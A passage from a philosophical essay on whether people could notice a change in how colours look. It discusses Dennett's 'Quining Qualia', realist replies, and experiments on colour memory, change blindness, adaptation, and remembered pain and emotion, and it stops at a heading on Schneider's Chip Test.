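A memory in a sensory format would keep much more overnight than the word "red" does, and it might preserve the apple's shade closely enough for the woman to notice a small shift. But a digital photograph also preserves shades very closely, as a set of numbers, and the file doesn't look red to anyone. Even if a memory trace is detailed or laid out like a picture, it may not contain what seeing the apple was like.

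Research on aphantasia provides evidence for this point. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine visual patterns. The researchers could tell from activity in the early visual cortex which features people were trying to imagine, even when those people had aphantasia. UNSW, which was involved in the work, says in its statement *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) that any images people with aphantasia produce remain unconscious. If so, the visual cortex can carry specific information about how something looks while the person experiences no image of it.

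Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery in aphantasia*, dispute that reading. The patterns resembled those that occur during seeing in people with typical imagery, but not in people with aphantasia. Scholz and colleagues conclude that the patterns in aphantasia shouldn't be called images, conscious or not. This leaves open the possibility that perception-like activity always comes with a felt image. Even on their interpretation, finding information about a stimulus in a sensory area isn't enough to show that the person has retained how it looked.

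The woman might not need a trace that feels like anything. An unconscious record of Monday's shade could be enough for her to sense a mismatch on Tuesday, but only if the look of red depends on the hue signals that the record preserves. If the look can change while those signals stay the same, even a very detailed record will match Tuesday's apple.

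## The view that there may be no fact to notice

The answers so far, that the woman with the apple would notice the change, miss it or misremember it, all assume that the look of red either changed overnight or stayed the same. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, gives reasons to doubt this assumption. In a satirical dictionary he compiled, to "quine" is to deny resolutely the existence or importance of something real. He accepts that people have conscious experiences and that those experiences have properties, but denies that any of these properties are private, intrinsic and directly known to their owner. Much of his case depends on memory.

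### The coffee tasters

Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn work for Maxwell House, where they help keep the coffee tasting the same year after year. After about six years, neither enjoys the coffee he once thought the best in the world. Chase says that the coffee tastes to him just as it always did, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed and he would still love the old taste if he could get it. He thinks something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some other part of him that analyses tastes. The other tasters agree that the coffee is the same, and Sanborn admits that he can't detect any change from one day to the next.

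Either man could be right about himself. But the way coffee tastes to Chase may have changed too slowly for him to notice while his standards stayed the same, and Sanborn's standards may have risen without his knowing it. Each might also have changed somewhat in both ways. They can be sure only that they used to like the coffee and now don't. Since liking depends on both how the coffee tastes to them and their standards, they can't tell from this which has changed.

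They will say that they remember the old taste. Dennett replies that people who return to a childhood classroom often find the desks smaller than they remember. Perhaps memory stored the desk's size relative to the child's standard for what counts as large, and that standard grew with the child. Sanborn's memory could mislead him in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that the coffee's richness was 7 when he was hired and his standard for good coffee was 5. If he remembers the coffee as "2 above my standard" and his standard is now 8, he will recall a richness of 10. Today's coffee is still 7, so he will think its richness has dropped by 3 when it hasn't changed.

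If recall uses a person's present machinery, Chase could make the opposite mistake. Suppose the richness he tastes has fallen from 7 to 4, while he still requires 5. When he recalls the old coffee he also gets a 4, so the taste seems unchanged, and he concludes that his standards must have risen.

Dennett thinks outsiders could judge what has changed better than either man. If Chase can't recognise a coffee in a blind tasting when the sips are minutes apart, his claim that the taste has stayed the same for six years looks weak. If he does very well and knows a lot about styles of coffee, his story about growing sophistication gains support. Finding a fault early in the path from Sanborn's tongue to his judgement would support Sanborn's account. But such tests work best when one factor has changed a great deal and the other hardly at all. They can't distinguish Chase's story from one in which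 the taste has shifted a little and his standards have shifted slightly less than he thinks.

### Two operations and one complaint

Dennett denies that moving the inversion into one person's mind improves on Locke's story of two people. He imagines a machine that feeds one person's visual experience into another person's brain through a cable. The receiver reports that the sky is yellow. When a technician turns the plug over, the receiver reports that it is blue. The only way to decide which plug position is right is to see which one makes the two people's reports agree, but they already had those reports as evidence before the machine was built. Dennett argues that memory is like the cable because it connects a person's earlier experiences with his later ones, and he can't use memory to check that the connection is right.

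A surgeon could therefore use either of two operations to make a patient wake up and exclaim that the grass has turned red. The first reverses the signals early in the colour pathway, such as in the optic nerve, so that everything further along takes the opposite of its normal value. On the usual view, this inverts the patient's felt qualities. The second leaves the pathway alone and reverses the links through which the brain compares today's colours with earlier ones. The felt qualities would then stay as they were, but each would match the wrong memory.

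If the surgeon performed both operations and their effects cancelled exactly, the patient would have no complaint at all.

| What the surgeon reverses | Felt quality of grass | Remembered colour it matches | Patient's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Normal | Green | No change |
| The colour pathway | Inverted | Red | The grass has turned red |
| The links to memory | Normal | Red | The grass has turned red |
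| Both | Inverted | Green | No change |

Either the top or the bottom row could describe the woman with the apple. Her report that nothing has changed rules out only the two rows between them.

### What Dennett infers about direct knowledge

The patient who sees red grass can't tell whether his felt qualities have inverted, because both operations have the same effect on everything he can introspect. If people knew their felt qualities directly, he should be able to tell. Dennett concludes that without outside help the patient knows no more about this than about somebody else's felt qualities. He compares Chase's confidence that the taste has stayed constant to a person's opinion about whether a room's temperature has stayed constant. Chase may be right, but he is guessing until somebody tests him. Dennett says people who make such claims are acting as "autopsychologists", forming theories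 about their own nervous systems from what they experience now and what they remember.

This is a problem for the view that the woman would notice a change because her memory keeps the look of Monday's apple. The patient with altered memory links also has a vivid sense of discovering a change, although his felt qualities are the same as before. Even a detailed sensory memory would reveal a change only if its comparison with her present experience worked properly, and she can't verify that by introspection.

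Dennett agrees with those who think that memory keeps only a description that a person could be wrong about whether her experience of red has changed. They usually take her failure to report a change to show how much could change without her knowing, while he takes it as a reason to doubt that there is a hidden quality to change. His reason is that felt qualities seemed worth believing in because each person knew her own better than anything else, yet she can't tell whether they are the same from one day to the next.

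Dennett also argues that the question "Is it the same taste?" may have no definite answer. When Chase tells his wife that the coffee tastes the same but that he now dislikes it, she replies that disliking it changes the experience. The more Chase thinks about this, the more he believes she is right. Dennett then imagines a pill that is supposed to make him enjoy cauliflower without changing its taste. He says that he would take the pill, enjoy the cauliflower and be unable to tell from his experience whether the taste had changed or only his reaction to it. If reactions are part of how something tastes, a taste isn't an intrinsic quality that stays the same when they change. Otherwise, Chase needs some way to separate the taste from his reaction, and his recollection of the taste is itself a reaction.

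Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, defends a similar view with an example from change blindness. A viewer doesn't notice that a car in a picture has turned from red to green during a flicker of the screen. If the felt quality of his experience turned green at once, he was wrong about it, and if it stayed red until he noticed the change, it can't explain how he noticed. Frankish proposes that an experience of red is the whole pattern of reactions that red things produce in a person, including beliefs, associations, emotions and bodily changes. On this proposal, the woman's experience is the same on both days if all her reactions are the same. If she still says "red" but the colour no longer cheers her up, her experience has changed somewhat, and someone who measured her reactions might find this out before she did.

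### The realist reply

A realist here is someone who believes that experiences really have felt qualities. She can accept nearly everything Dennett says about the coffee tasters and still deny his conclusion, since not knowing about a change doesn't mean there was none. *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* (1997), a critique of his position, points out that someone can believe in felt qualities and also hold that people's judgements about how things seem to them may be mistaken. It defines the belief modestly, as the view that perception normally produces particular, personal, subjective qualities. This leaves open whether those qualities are physical, and it doesn't imply that anybody can track them over six years. A realist of this kind can explain the case of Frankish's viewer by saying that the felt quality turned green and he failed to notice.

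Suppose one man draws a card on Monday, looks at it and burns it, and another man does the same on Tuesday. If they never meet, nobody will ever know whether the cards matched, but either they did or they didn't. The realist can say the same about the two looks of the apple. The woman experienced each of them, and whether they differ depends only on what each was like.

Dennett would question the comparison, because a card has a suit and a number that anyone in the room could have read. Some people insist that they at least know what their experience is like right now. Dennett likens them to Wittgenstein's man who puts his hand on top of his head to prove that he knows how tall he is. The man can't be wrong, but only because he hasn't made a claim that could be false. Dennett also quotes Charles Sanders Peirce, who granted that his sensation of red today was like yesterday's but thought the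 likeness consisted only in whatever physiological force made him recognise it as the same.

The realist has a good reply, which is that two reds can plainly look different side by side, and it would be odd if looks were definite enough to differ then but not from one day to the next. This reply is most convincing for a change as large as red to blue. Dennett's suggestion that there is no exact answer seems quite plausible for Chase's coffee, because the taste and his dislike of it are so hard to separate.

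Dennett's other evidence for confusion about felt qualities comes from neurology. A patient described in 1966 could match and sort colours without error but couldn't name the ones he saw, and didn't know anything was wrong. A patient described in 1980 said that colours looked "drained out". When Dennett asked philosophers what had happened to such patients' felt qualities, some were certain but disagreed completely with one another, and others didn't know what to say. The 1997 critique calls it a flawed argument to demand that a theory of felt qualities help explain particular disorders. That seems fair, since people can disagree about how an illness has affected a patient without being confused about what an experience is.

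### Whether brain evidence could separate the operations

An investigator could find out which operation the surgeon performed by looking for the altered tissue. She might also be able to tell without opening the skull, by testing which pairs of paint samples the patient can tell apart side by side. If the asymmetries of human colour vision arise later in the brain than the point where the surgeon reversed the pathway, that reversal should change the results. Reversing only the links to memory should not. So for human colour vision, the two operations might be easier to distinguish than Dennett supposes.

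We can know which operation a patient had without knowing what happened to his felt qualities. Dennett shows this with another operation, which reverses Chase's taste connections so that sugar tastes salty. Chase gradually recovers until he passes every test as he would have before. Suppose physiologists discover that his brain managed this by adjusting the process that compares present tastes with past ones. Sugar may still taste salty to him, but he has adjusted his memories and no longer notices anything odd. Or the comparison may happen before the felt quality arises, in which case sugar tastes sweet to him again. Both accounts fit the physiology, and Chase can't tell them apart either.

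The same uncertainty affects the original pair of operations. Dennett stipulates that altering the memory links leaves the felt qualities alone. But Lau and his co-authors propose that red feels the way it does because of its place among the other colours in the brain's memory. If they are right, altering those links could change how the grass looks.

The realist can treat the stage at which felt qualities arise as a theoretical question and look for the account that best explains a wide range of cases. Dennett allows some evidence of this sort. He cites neurons early in the visual system that respond to illusory edges as strongly as to real ones, which suggests, but doesn't quite prove, that the illusion begins there and not in later judgement. But any theory of where felt qualities arise has to start from people's reports, which depend on both the felt quality and the person's response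 to it. Brain evidence could make one account of the patient more probable than the other only if a theory of consciousness already had independent support.

### Clark on observing experience

The idea that the patient should be able to tell what has happened to him is appealing partly because the mind is pictured as an audience watching its own experiences. Clark (2005) argues in *Killing the Observer* that nobody watches their experiences in this way. When a woman looks at an apple, light from it leads her brain to form a representation that helps guide her behaviour, but no observer inside her looks at that representation. Her brain also doesn't represent how it codes colours, because she needs information about apples, not about the coding. According to Clark, this is why red seems simple and impossible to describe, even though the coding has several dimensions. She can't see those dimensions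 because she consists of the process and doesn't observe it.

Clark infers that there are no private facts about experience. He says that someone who thinks "My blue is like this" learns only how blue relates to other colours and what it represents, even though the sentence sounds informative. His opponents include Max Velmans, who thinks that people can observe their own experiences in a way that no outsider can, and Ned Block, who thinks that the felt quality of an experience is different from the information it carries. Clark thinks that views like Velmans's confuse the feeling of being a self who faces the world with being a self who faces its own experiences.

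A realist can reject the inner audience and still believe in felt qualities. Philosophers who think we are directly acquainted with our experience need not treat that acquaintance as a kind of perception. And even if "my red is like this" conveys no information to the woman, "red looks different from how it looked on Monday" would be quite informative to her.

On Clark's own view, the woman could also be wrong about more than on Dennett's. Clark accepts that qualia exist and identifies them with the contents of sensory representations, which he thinks correspond to particular values in the brain's coding of colour. If those values shifted overnight, so did the look of the apple. A scientist with good enough instruments could discover the change even if the woman had no way of knowing about it, so there would be a public fact about the change but no private one.

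### Shabasson on having and knowing an experience

Shabasson argues that realism is incoherent whether or not people can be wrong about their experiences. He first assumes that they can, and imagines a chamber that holds one person for ten minutes. On one setting she is in agony but is aware of it as intense pleasure, and she later remembers it as pleasure. On the other setting she has intense pleasure that she takes for agony. Shabasson bets that anyone would choose the agony that seems like pleasure. If so, only how an experience seems to a person matters to her, and the underlying experience makes no difference.

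A reviewer of the paper suggested that the experience might be real even if it had no effects. Shabasson answers that the problem is that the experience no longer explains what being in the chamber is like, as it was meant to, rather than that it lacks effects. But he can't discard the experience and keep the awareness, because the awareness would then be awareness of nothing.

A realist might dispute the bet because the occupant's favourable memory is weak evidence, since it records what she believed in the chamber. A patient who suffers terribly in an operation has still suffered, even if she remembers nothing. Shabasson can reply that the occupant was also glad of her choice during the ten minutes. Many realists would concede this and say that such a chamber is impossible because nobody can be so wrong about a present experience.

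Shabasson argues against them that experience becomes impossible to define. If nobody can have an experience without knowing that it is one, he says, this knowledge must be part of the definition. An experience would then be a state with certain other features that its subject knows to be an experience, which is as unhelpful as defining a cow as something that Prince Charles knows to be a cow. He concludes that no state could meet the definition and that felt qualities are probably an illusion, though he can't rule out that the human mind is too limited to understand consciousness.

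This inference is too quick, because something can always accompany an experience without being part of what defines it. Suppose there were a being that had to exist and had to know everything. Nothing could be a cow without the being knowing it, but a biologist could define cows without mentioning the being, and there could still be cows. Similarly, an experience's other features might guarantee that its subject knows about it, even if that knowledge isn't part of the definition.

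The chamber also involves a mistake about a current experience, while the woman's mistake is about Monday. A realist who thinks that people can't be wrong about their present experiences can say that on Monday she knew exactly how the apple looked, and on Tuesday she knows exactly how it looks, but she has no way to compare the two.

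## What experiments show about memory for colour, pain and feeling

The woman with the apple can compare how it looks on Tuesday only with what she remembers of how it looked on Monday. Psychologists can measure some of what people remember. They show someone a colour, remove it and ask the person to reproduce it, or they change a scene and ask whether anything changed. Nobody has tested the apple case itself, and the closest experiments on colour memory last seconds rather than a night.

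### How much of a hue survives

In *Why Some Colors Appear More Memorable Than Others*, Bae, Olkkonen and colleagues (2015) asked people to match a colour on a wheel of 180 hues, equal in lightness and saturation and spaced 2 degrees apart. In the memory version, a coloured square appeared for 0.1 seconds, followed by a blank screen for 0.9 seconds and then the wheel. In the version without a delay, the square stayed in view while the person chose. Only three students did the memory version, but each made 3,600 matches. Eight did the version without a delay. Two other groups, of ten and five, established the colour categories by naming each hue and by picking the best example of each colour word.

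People's answers shifted towards the centre of each hue's colour category, so a green close to blue tended to be reported as greener than it was. The average shift was 5.6 degrees after the delay and 2.8 degrees with the square in view. The answers also varied more after the delay, with a standard deviation of about 15 degrees, compared with 11 without it. These are rough conversions from the precision figures, and both include errors in choosing and clicking. The memory error invented earlier for the drifting apple, also 15 degrees, is about right for a delay of one second.

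People remember more about a colour than its category, at least for a short time. An error of 15 degrees is large, but much smaller than we should expect if they kept only a word. The wheel had about six categories, averaging 60 degrees each, so someone who remembered only "green" could have clicked anywhere in the greens. In *Action Planning Mediates Guidance of Visual Attention from Working Memory*, participants had to tell apart nine hues within one colour category, and they remembered the right one about 71 per cent of the time, compared with a third by guessing.

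People also seem to use the colour's category. Bae and colleagues simulated an observer that stores both a hue and a category label, and its errors resembled people's fairly well. Across the 180 hues, its biases correlated at 0.65 with those of people in the memory version of the task. A simulated observer that stored only the label did worse. One that stored only the hue did worst, with correlations near zero, as expected, because nothing would bias its errors in either direction.

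The hues that people pulled strongly when remembering a square were mostly the ones that other people pulled while looking at it, when they had no need to keep the colour in mind by saying "green" to themselves. Bae and colleagues therefore think that the pull begins in perception and that memory amplifies it. They can't rule out that people have a general expectation about which hues are likely and rely on it more as their memory gets noisier. Olkkonen and Allred (2014), in *Short-Term Memory Affects Color Perception in Context*, found that the effect of surroundings on how a colour looks became much weaker when people had to remember the colour briefly before comparing it with another. They favour a similar explanation based on expectations.

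The direction of the pull is less certain than its existence. In four experiments with 205 people, Kelly and Heit (2014, *Representational shifts made visible*) found that remembered hues moved away from the best example of their category after delays of half a second or 5 seconds. Participants judged whether they had seen a patch before, rather than picking its colour from a wheel. People may use the category differently in different tasks. Bae and colleagues list many earlier studies that also disagree with one another, and three people are too few to settle which way memory shifts.

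Either way, a biased record can cause false reports of change as well as missed ones. Suppose the woman's apple stays the same. Going by the colour-wheel averages, she would remember its hue as about 3 degrees nearer the middle of "red" than it looks to her now, so she might be inclined to say it had shifted slightly. But her memory for hue varies so much that she probably wouldn't trust such a small difference.

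### Slow changes in full view

Change blindness usually depends on something, such as a flicker, that hides the moment of change. In 2000 Simons, Franconeri and Reimer showed that it can also occur without this. They made an object in a picture fade in or out, or change colour, over about 12 seconds, and people who were looking for changes still missed many of them.

Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, studied what people remember of a colour after they have missed its change. Each person watched one 20-second video of a scene in which a large area in the middle, such as the floor of a room, changed colour over 16 seconds. In the first experiment, with 205 people, the area went from yellow to orange or from blue to purple. A cover then hid the area, and people judged whether a new picture matched what they had seen just before it was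 hidden.

In their second experiment, the researchers asked about the slow change directly for the first time, and classed 96.6 per cent of the 417 participants as blind to it. The participants knew that things might change, and each video also contained three quick changes that were fairly easy to spot. The figure depends on the materials, however. *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* describes earlier experiments in which colour changes were consistently harder to notice in some pictures than in others, whatever the pair of colours.

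The researchers used two kinds of cover: a plain grey one, which should leave a fleeting visual trace intact, and a busy cartoon, which should wipe it out. After the grey cover, people accepted the final colour as a match more often than the starting colour. After the cartoon, they accepted the starting colour, the final colour and one halfway between them about equally often, but accepted a quite different colour less often. Frey and colleagues conclude that people had a precise record that lasted only briefly and a durable one too coarse to separate the stages of the change, neither of which would have helped them notice it. Each person made only one such judgement. The second experiment produced a similar pattern, but the difference between the two covers was not statistically reliable there.

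The durable record looks much like the one that the propositional view describes. But someone who had stored "the floor is yellow" for 20 seconds could have caught the change to orange, just as Perry caught the switch between his coloured cards. Perhaps people never put the colour into words at first, or perhaps they revised the description as the floor changed. A description reveals a change only if the person makes it early enough, doesn't revise it and later consults it. People can therefore fail to report a change even when the old and new colours have different names.

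There is good evidence, from dots rather than colours, that people revise their records without realizing it. In *Action blindness in response to gradual changes*, Berberian, Chambaron-Ginhac and Cleeremans (2010) showed 45 students a pattern of twelve dots for 5 seconds and had them rebuild it from memory, repeating this sixteen times. For one group of fifteen, the pattern turned by 2 degrees each time, although the researchers had said it would stay the same. By the end it had turned by 30 degrees, and eleven of the fifteen had noticed nothing. Yet the patterns the group built had turned by 23 degrees on average, and the students who missed the change turned theirs as far as those who noticed it.

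The researchers then offered the students five patterns and asked which they had seen. Three of the five had appeared earlier, as the first, eighth and last patterns. Each of the eleven students picked only one. Three chose the first, four the eighth and four the last. They were about as confident as students for whom the pattern had never moved. When the first and last patterns then appeared one right after the other, everyone noticed a difference.

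Berberian and colleagues think the rotation in the rebuilt patterns shows that the students were unconsciously sensitive to the change. That may claim too much, because the students rebuilt each pattern straight after seeing it, and copying sixteen slightly different patterns would produce the same rotation even if the students weren't sensitive to the differences. But the students whose pattern turned also rebuilt it less accurately, even after the researchers discounted the rotation. Their errors were about 2 centimetres, compared with 1 for students whose pattern stayed still, perhaps because traces of the older patterns interfered.

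Berberian and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hollingworth and Henderson in which a scene turned 1 degree at a time. Half the viewers still hadn't noticed the change after 48 degrees. But if the original view returned after 20 or 30 degrees, most viewers saw the change at once, so what they remembered must have moved along with the scene. The same would happen to the woman with the drifting apple if she renewed her record of it every day.

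The students' expectations also mattered a great deal. The researchers told another group of fifteen to expect a different pattern each time, and all fifteen reported a change. People normally assume that apples and sofas keep their colours, so in daily life they are more like the group that expected no change.

### A colour that lags behind

All these explanations assume that people saw each stage of the change but failed to remember or compare them. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, suggest that the failure may begin earlier, because perception blends the present with the recent past. They showed people a cartoon couch whose hue changed steadily for up to 40 seconds. They stopped at a random point and asked what hue the couch was at that moment. Each person did this only once, so nobody knew in advance that the couch could change.

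In the first experiment, the 197 people included in the analysis chose a hue that was on average 14 degrees behind the true one. The gap grew with the length of the change, whereas it would have stayed the same if people had seen everything a few seconds late. In a second experiment, with 198 people, the question appeared while the couch was still on the screen. The average answer was 18 degrees behind, and 78 per cent said they hadn't noticed any change. In a third, the couch suddenly turned into a boat of the same hue when the question appeared, and the average gap fell to less than 6 degrees. Perception of one object draws less on the recent appearance of a different object, so Frey and Whitney see this as evidence that the lag is perceptual and not a habit in how people answer.

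If Frey and Whitney are right, many people missed the change partly because the couch's colour seemed to them to change less than it actually did. The results from people who noticed nothing only partly support this. In the second experiment, their answers hardly depended on how far the hue had moved, so they could also have been remembering the couch's original colour and reporting that. The effect was much smaller in the laboratory, where twelve people did many trials on a calibrated screen and were 3 degrees behind on average. Frey and Whitney measured hue differently there, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

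### Unseen or forgotten

When someone says that she noticed no change, she may never have experienced it, or she may have experienced it and forgotten. The dispute between these explanations is sharpest over an experiment in virtual reality. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, put 160 people into filmed scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsal, through a headset that tracked their eyes. They could look around as they liked. In the fifth scene, after 7 seconds, the colour began to drain from everything except the area around the point where the person was looking. Within 5 seconds the rest was entirely black and white, and it stayed that way for 8 more. The coloured area moved with the eyes. Forty people saw each of four sizes:

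| Radius of the coloured area | People who noticed nothing |
|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 30% |
| 17.5 degrees | 50% |
| 25 degrees | 65% |
| 32.5 degrees | 83% |

A radius of 10 degrees is about 10 centimetres at arm's length, and a circle that size covers less than 5 per cent of the visual field. Most people noticed something in that condition, but a remarkable 30 per cent did not. The researchers asked each person four questions, from whether anything had seemed strange to whether anything had been different about the colours, and then showed them the same scene again with the effect pointed out. People counted as unaware only if they had answered no to every question and then confirmed that they had missed the effect. Everyone could see the grey edges on the second showing, so the limits of the eye don't explain the result. In a follow-up, twenty people deliberately watched for the loss of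 colour, and on average they detected it half the time when it began about 37.5 degrees from where they were looking.

Cohen and colleagues favour the view that the unaware participants never experienced the greyness. They argue that it would be surprising if someone were aware that over 95 per cent of her visual world had lost its colour and then immediately forgot it. They also cite earlier studies designed to separate blindness from forgetting, which supported blindness. Still, they concede that an experiment like theirs may be logically unable to settle the matter, because participants report what they experienced only afterwards.

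Their first argument is weaker than it sounds, because they assume that the greyness would have been striking. Someone who thinks people experienced the greyness and then forgot it can say that people experience the edges of a scene faintly and without attention, and forget faint things quickly. But the edges were grey until the end of the scene, and the questions began at once, so people would have had to forget even what their last view of the scene was like.

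Block and others suggest that people may instead experience the greyness without the experience ever becoming available to attention or memory, so they have nothing to forget. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, argues that vision away from the centre keeps a great deal of useful information but loses what many laboratory tasks require, and that some of those tasks are simply hard. She therefore thinks that doing badly on them doesn't show that the person's experience was poor.

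Asking sooner doesn't remove the difficulty, because an answer always comes at least slightly after the experience it describes, and fast enough forgetting could fit any result. Telling people in advance to watch the edges changes what they attend to, which may change what they experience. But the sooner the question comes, the faster the forgetting must be to explain the result. If a person loses an experience within a fraction of a second, before it affects anything she thinks or does, it is hard to say how this differs from never having noticed it.

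If the edges never came to look grey, there was no change in experience to report, and the noticing principle is unaffected. If they did look grey for a time, experience changed a great deal and people didn't report it, because of a failure of memory or access. Chalmers could still reply that these people weren't attending to the edges. That reply works less well for the slow changes of colour, since they took place in the middle of the picture.

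It is also unclear why people were so confident that they saw colour everywhere. In *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* (Hawkins, Evans and colleagues, 2022), people became worse at judging how varied the colours were in parts of the periphery they were barely attending to, and their confidence ratings showed that they knew it. So people can recognise the limits of their peripheral vision when a task requires them to think about it. The people in the headset had no such task and were astonished to learn what they had missed. Memory may supply the missing colour, or people may just assume it is there because the world is colourful. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* leaves open whether the brain rebuilds the periphery from past experience all the time or only when it matters for behaviour.

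Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, tried to test the role of memory by having twelve people learn five scenes in virtual reality. The participants then turned towards a familiar view whose edges had lost their colour. Before turning, half of them saw the neighbouring part of the scene and half saw plain grey. A third of the first group noticed the loss of colour, and nobody in the second group did. The researchers conclude that memory of a place shapes what people become aware of there. But if each person had one such trial, as the description suggests, only two of the six people in the first group noticed, and chance could easily produce that difference between the groups.

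### When the eye itself changes

When a change lasts for months, memory has more time to fail and the visual system has time to adjust. The lens of the eye yellows with age and absorbs more blue light, but colours look fairly stable because the visual system compensates. Cataract surgery removes the yellowed lens in a few minutes, and patients often say that everything looks bluer afterwards.

In 2004 Delahunt and colleagues followed four such patients, aged between 63 and 84, for up to a year. They measured which light looked white to each patient before the operation and at intervals after it. Just after surgery, a light had to be yellower than before to look white, since ordinary white now looked bluish. Over several months the patients' choices moved back towards those they had made before surgery. Four patients is a small sample, but the method suits this purpose because the patients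 only had to judge whether a light looked tinted now, without remembering how white used to look.

The measurement fits two accounts. White paper may have come to look as it had before the operation, or it may have gone on looking bluish while the patients' standard for "white" shifted to match. If the visual system had reduced its response to blue light, the paper would again produce the same signals further along in the brain as before the operation, and we would expect it to look the same too. If only the standard had shifted, the patients would be like Dennett's coffee taster Chase, who can't tell a change in taste from a change in his own standards.

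A comparison within a single eye supports the first account. A yellow pigment covers the centre of the retina and thins out rapidly away from it, so the centre receives less blue light than the area around it. Webster, Halen and colleagues (2010), in *Colour appearance and compensation in the near periphery*, had people choose white and various other hues at the centre of vision and 8 degrees to the side. The choices at the two places were much more alike than the difference in pigment predicted. People are unlikely to have different standards for "white" at the two places, so the visual system itself presumably compensates for the pigment. This makes it plausible that the visual system also compensates after cataract surgery. A patient who has had surgery on only one eye could test this by covering each eye in turn, since she would need to remember a colour for only a second or so.

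Colour-rotating goggles produce a much larger change. In 2015 Grush and colleagues reported on two people who saw the world through a camera and a pair of small screens that shifted every hue by 120 degrees, so that red things looked blue, blue things green and green things red. One wore the device for several hours a day for a week, and the other for six days without a break. At first, objects seemed to change colour when the lighting changed, which they normally don't, but their colours later became stable again. Food and faces that had looked repellent became more acceptable. But there was no clear sign that red things had gone back to looking red.

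The goggle experiment is the closest anyone has come to reproducing Wittgenstein's case of a man who wakes to find red things looking blue, but it doesn't show what would eventually happen to him. Only two people wore the goggles, both members of the research team, and six days is very little compared with a lifetime of seeing colours. If someone wore the goggles for ten years and came to say that tomatoes looked normal, she could tell whether the old look of red had come back only by remembering it from ten years before.

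Grush and colleagues tried to avoid relying on what wearers said by testing their quick, automatic responses. One test was the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. These tests are harder to fake than a considered report, but they measure how strongly a colour has become linked to a word or an object. New links could form while colours still looked rotated, so passing every such test would show that a wearer had adapted, but not that colours looked to her as they had before.

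### Remembered pain

An experimenter can check a person's memory for colour against the light on the screen. Pain has no such outside standard, so researchers have compared what people say later with what they said at the time. In 1996 Redelmeier and Kahneman did this with 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having treatment for kidney stones. The patients rated their pain every minute during the procedure and afterwards judged how much pain there had been in total.

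The later judgements depended heavily on two things, the worst pain and the pain in the last few minutes. How long the procedure had taken made almost no difference, although some lasted only a few minutes and others about an hour. As a result, a patient can remember more pain as less. In this example with invented ratings, the longer procedure contains everything in the shorter one and then some milder pain:

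| Procedure | Pain each minute | Sum | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 |
| Longer | 2, 5, 8, 5, 2 | 22 | 5 |

If patients judge a procedure by the average of their worst and last pain ratings, adding a less painful ending will make it seem better, even though it lasts longer. In 2003 Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested this in a randomized trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than the rest of the procedure. These patients remembered the whole procedure as somewhat less unpleasant than the others did.

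So people's reports of past pain go wrong in a predictable way, even within an hour or so, but the error is in summing up the pain. A patient could remember exactly how the worst moment felt and still be poor at adding up forty minutes of pain. The study doesn't show whether patients remembered the felt quality of any single moment, which Pruss doubts he remembers from stubbing his toe.

The ratings used as the standard of comparison are also reports. Comparing a "7" given in the tenth minute with a later description can reveal only differences that affected what the patient reported. If the same stimulus had begun to hurt in a different way, but the patient had kept calling it "7", the ratings would have stayed the same. For the same reason, keeping a diary would do little to help the woman with the apple.

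### Remembered emotion

Robinson and Clore argued in a 2002 review that a feeling can't be stored and brought back, so people have to work out how they felt. On their account, someone reporting a current emotion can draw on the feeling itself. If the question is about last Tuesday, she recalls what happened and infers how she must have felt. For longer periods, she may rely on general beliefs instead of memories of particular occasions. These can be beliefs about situations, such as that holidays are fun, or about herself, such as that she is a cheerful person.

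Some of their evidence comes from how long people take to answer. In experiments they published the same year, people judged how strongly they had felt various emotions over periods ranging from the present moment to years. Answers got slower as the period lengthened to a few weeks, as one would expect if people were searching through more and more occasions. Beyond that, answers stopped getting slower, which suggests that people had stopped searching and relied on their general beliefs instead. Differences between men and women also suggest that people use such beliefs. Women tend to describe themselves as more emotional than men do when they speak generally, but the difference largely disappears when both rate their feelings as they occur.

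This is the strongest support in psychology for a purely propositional memory of feeling. It goes further than the argument about the apple requires, since that argument assumes that the woman at least has a record of Monday. If she answers as Robinson and Clore's subjects seem to, she may be relying on her beliefs that apples are red and that her eyes are fine when she says the apple looks the same, in which case her report would be no evidence about Monday.

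But the evidence shows only what people use to answer, and they may remember more. Answering from a general belief is quicker than going back over a month of days, so people might do it even if they had kept a vivid record of each day. The claim that feelings can't be stored is more a premise of Robinson and Clore's account than a result of the timing experiments. Most of their cases also involve summing up over days or weeks, while the woman only has to remember one look at one apple the day before.

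### Every change was also a change in function

In all these experiments, something changed besides the subject's experience. Orange light reached people's eyes instead of yellow, or the lens stopped absorbing blue light, or a patient pressed a different number. An instrument could have recorded each of these changes without anyone reporting how the experience felt. The design depends on this, because experimenters can say that people missed a change only if they know that one took place.

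An experimenter could not detect a change in felt quality that left functional organization intact, so no experiment of this kind could include one.

The results support the modest version of the argument, in which the apple shifts from one red to a slightly different red and the shift also alters the signals in the woman's brain. None of these studies tested colour memory overnight, but memory is unlikely to be better after a night than after one second, so she would very probably miss a shift of 5 or 10 degrees.

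These experiments give less support to the idea that red could turn to blue overnight without her saying so. Most of the large changes that people missed were slow or away from the centre of attention. The students who had missed the slow turning of the dots did notice it when they saw the first and last patterns one after the other. This isn't evidence for the noticing principle, because they noticed only because the two patterns affected their eyes and brains differently, and a change in felt quality alone would not have had that effect.

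## Tests that replace part of a brain and ask the subject

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed replacing part of a person's brain with a chip and then asking the person whether her experience has changed. Her Chip Test resembles Chalmers's thought experiments about replacing neurons with silicon, but she intends it as a procedure that surgeons might one day carry out. The subject would have to compare her present experience with her earlier experience by introspection, so the test's value depends on what changes she could notice.

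### The Chip Test

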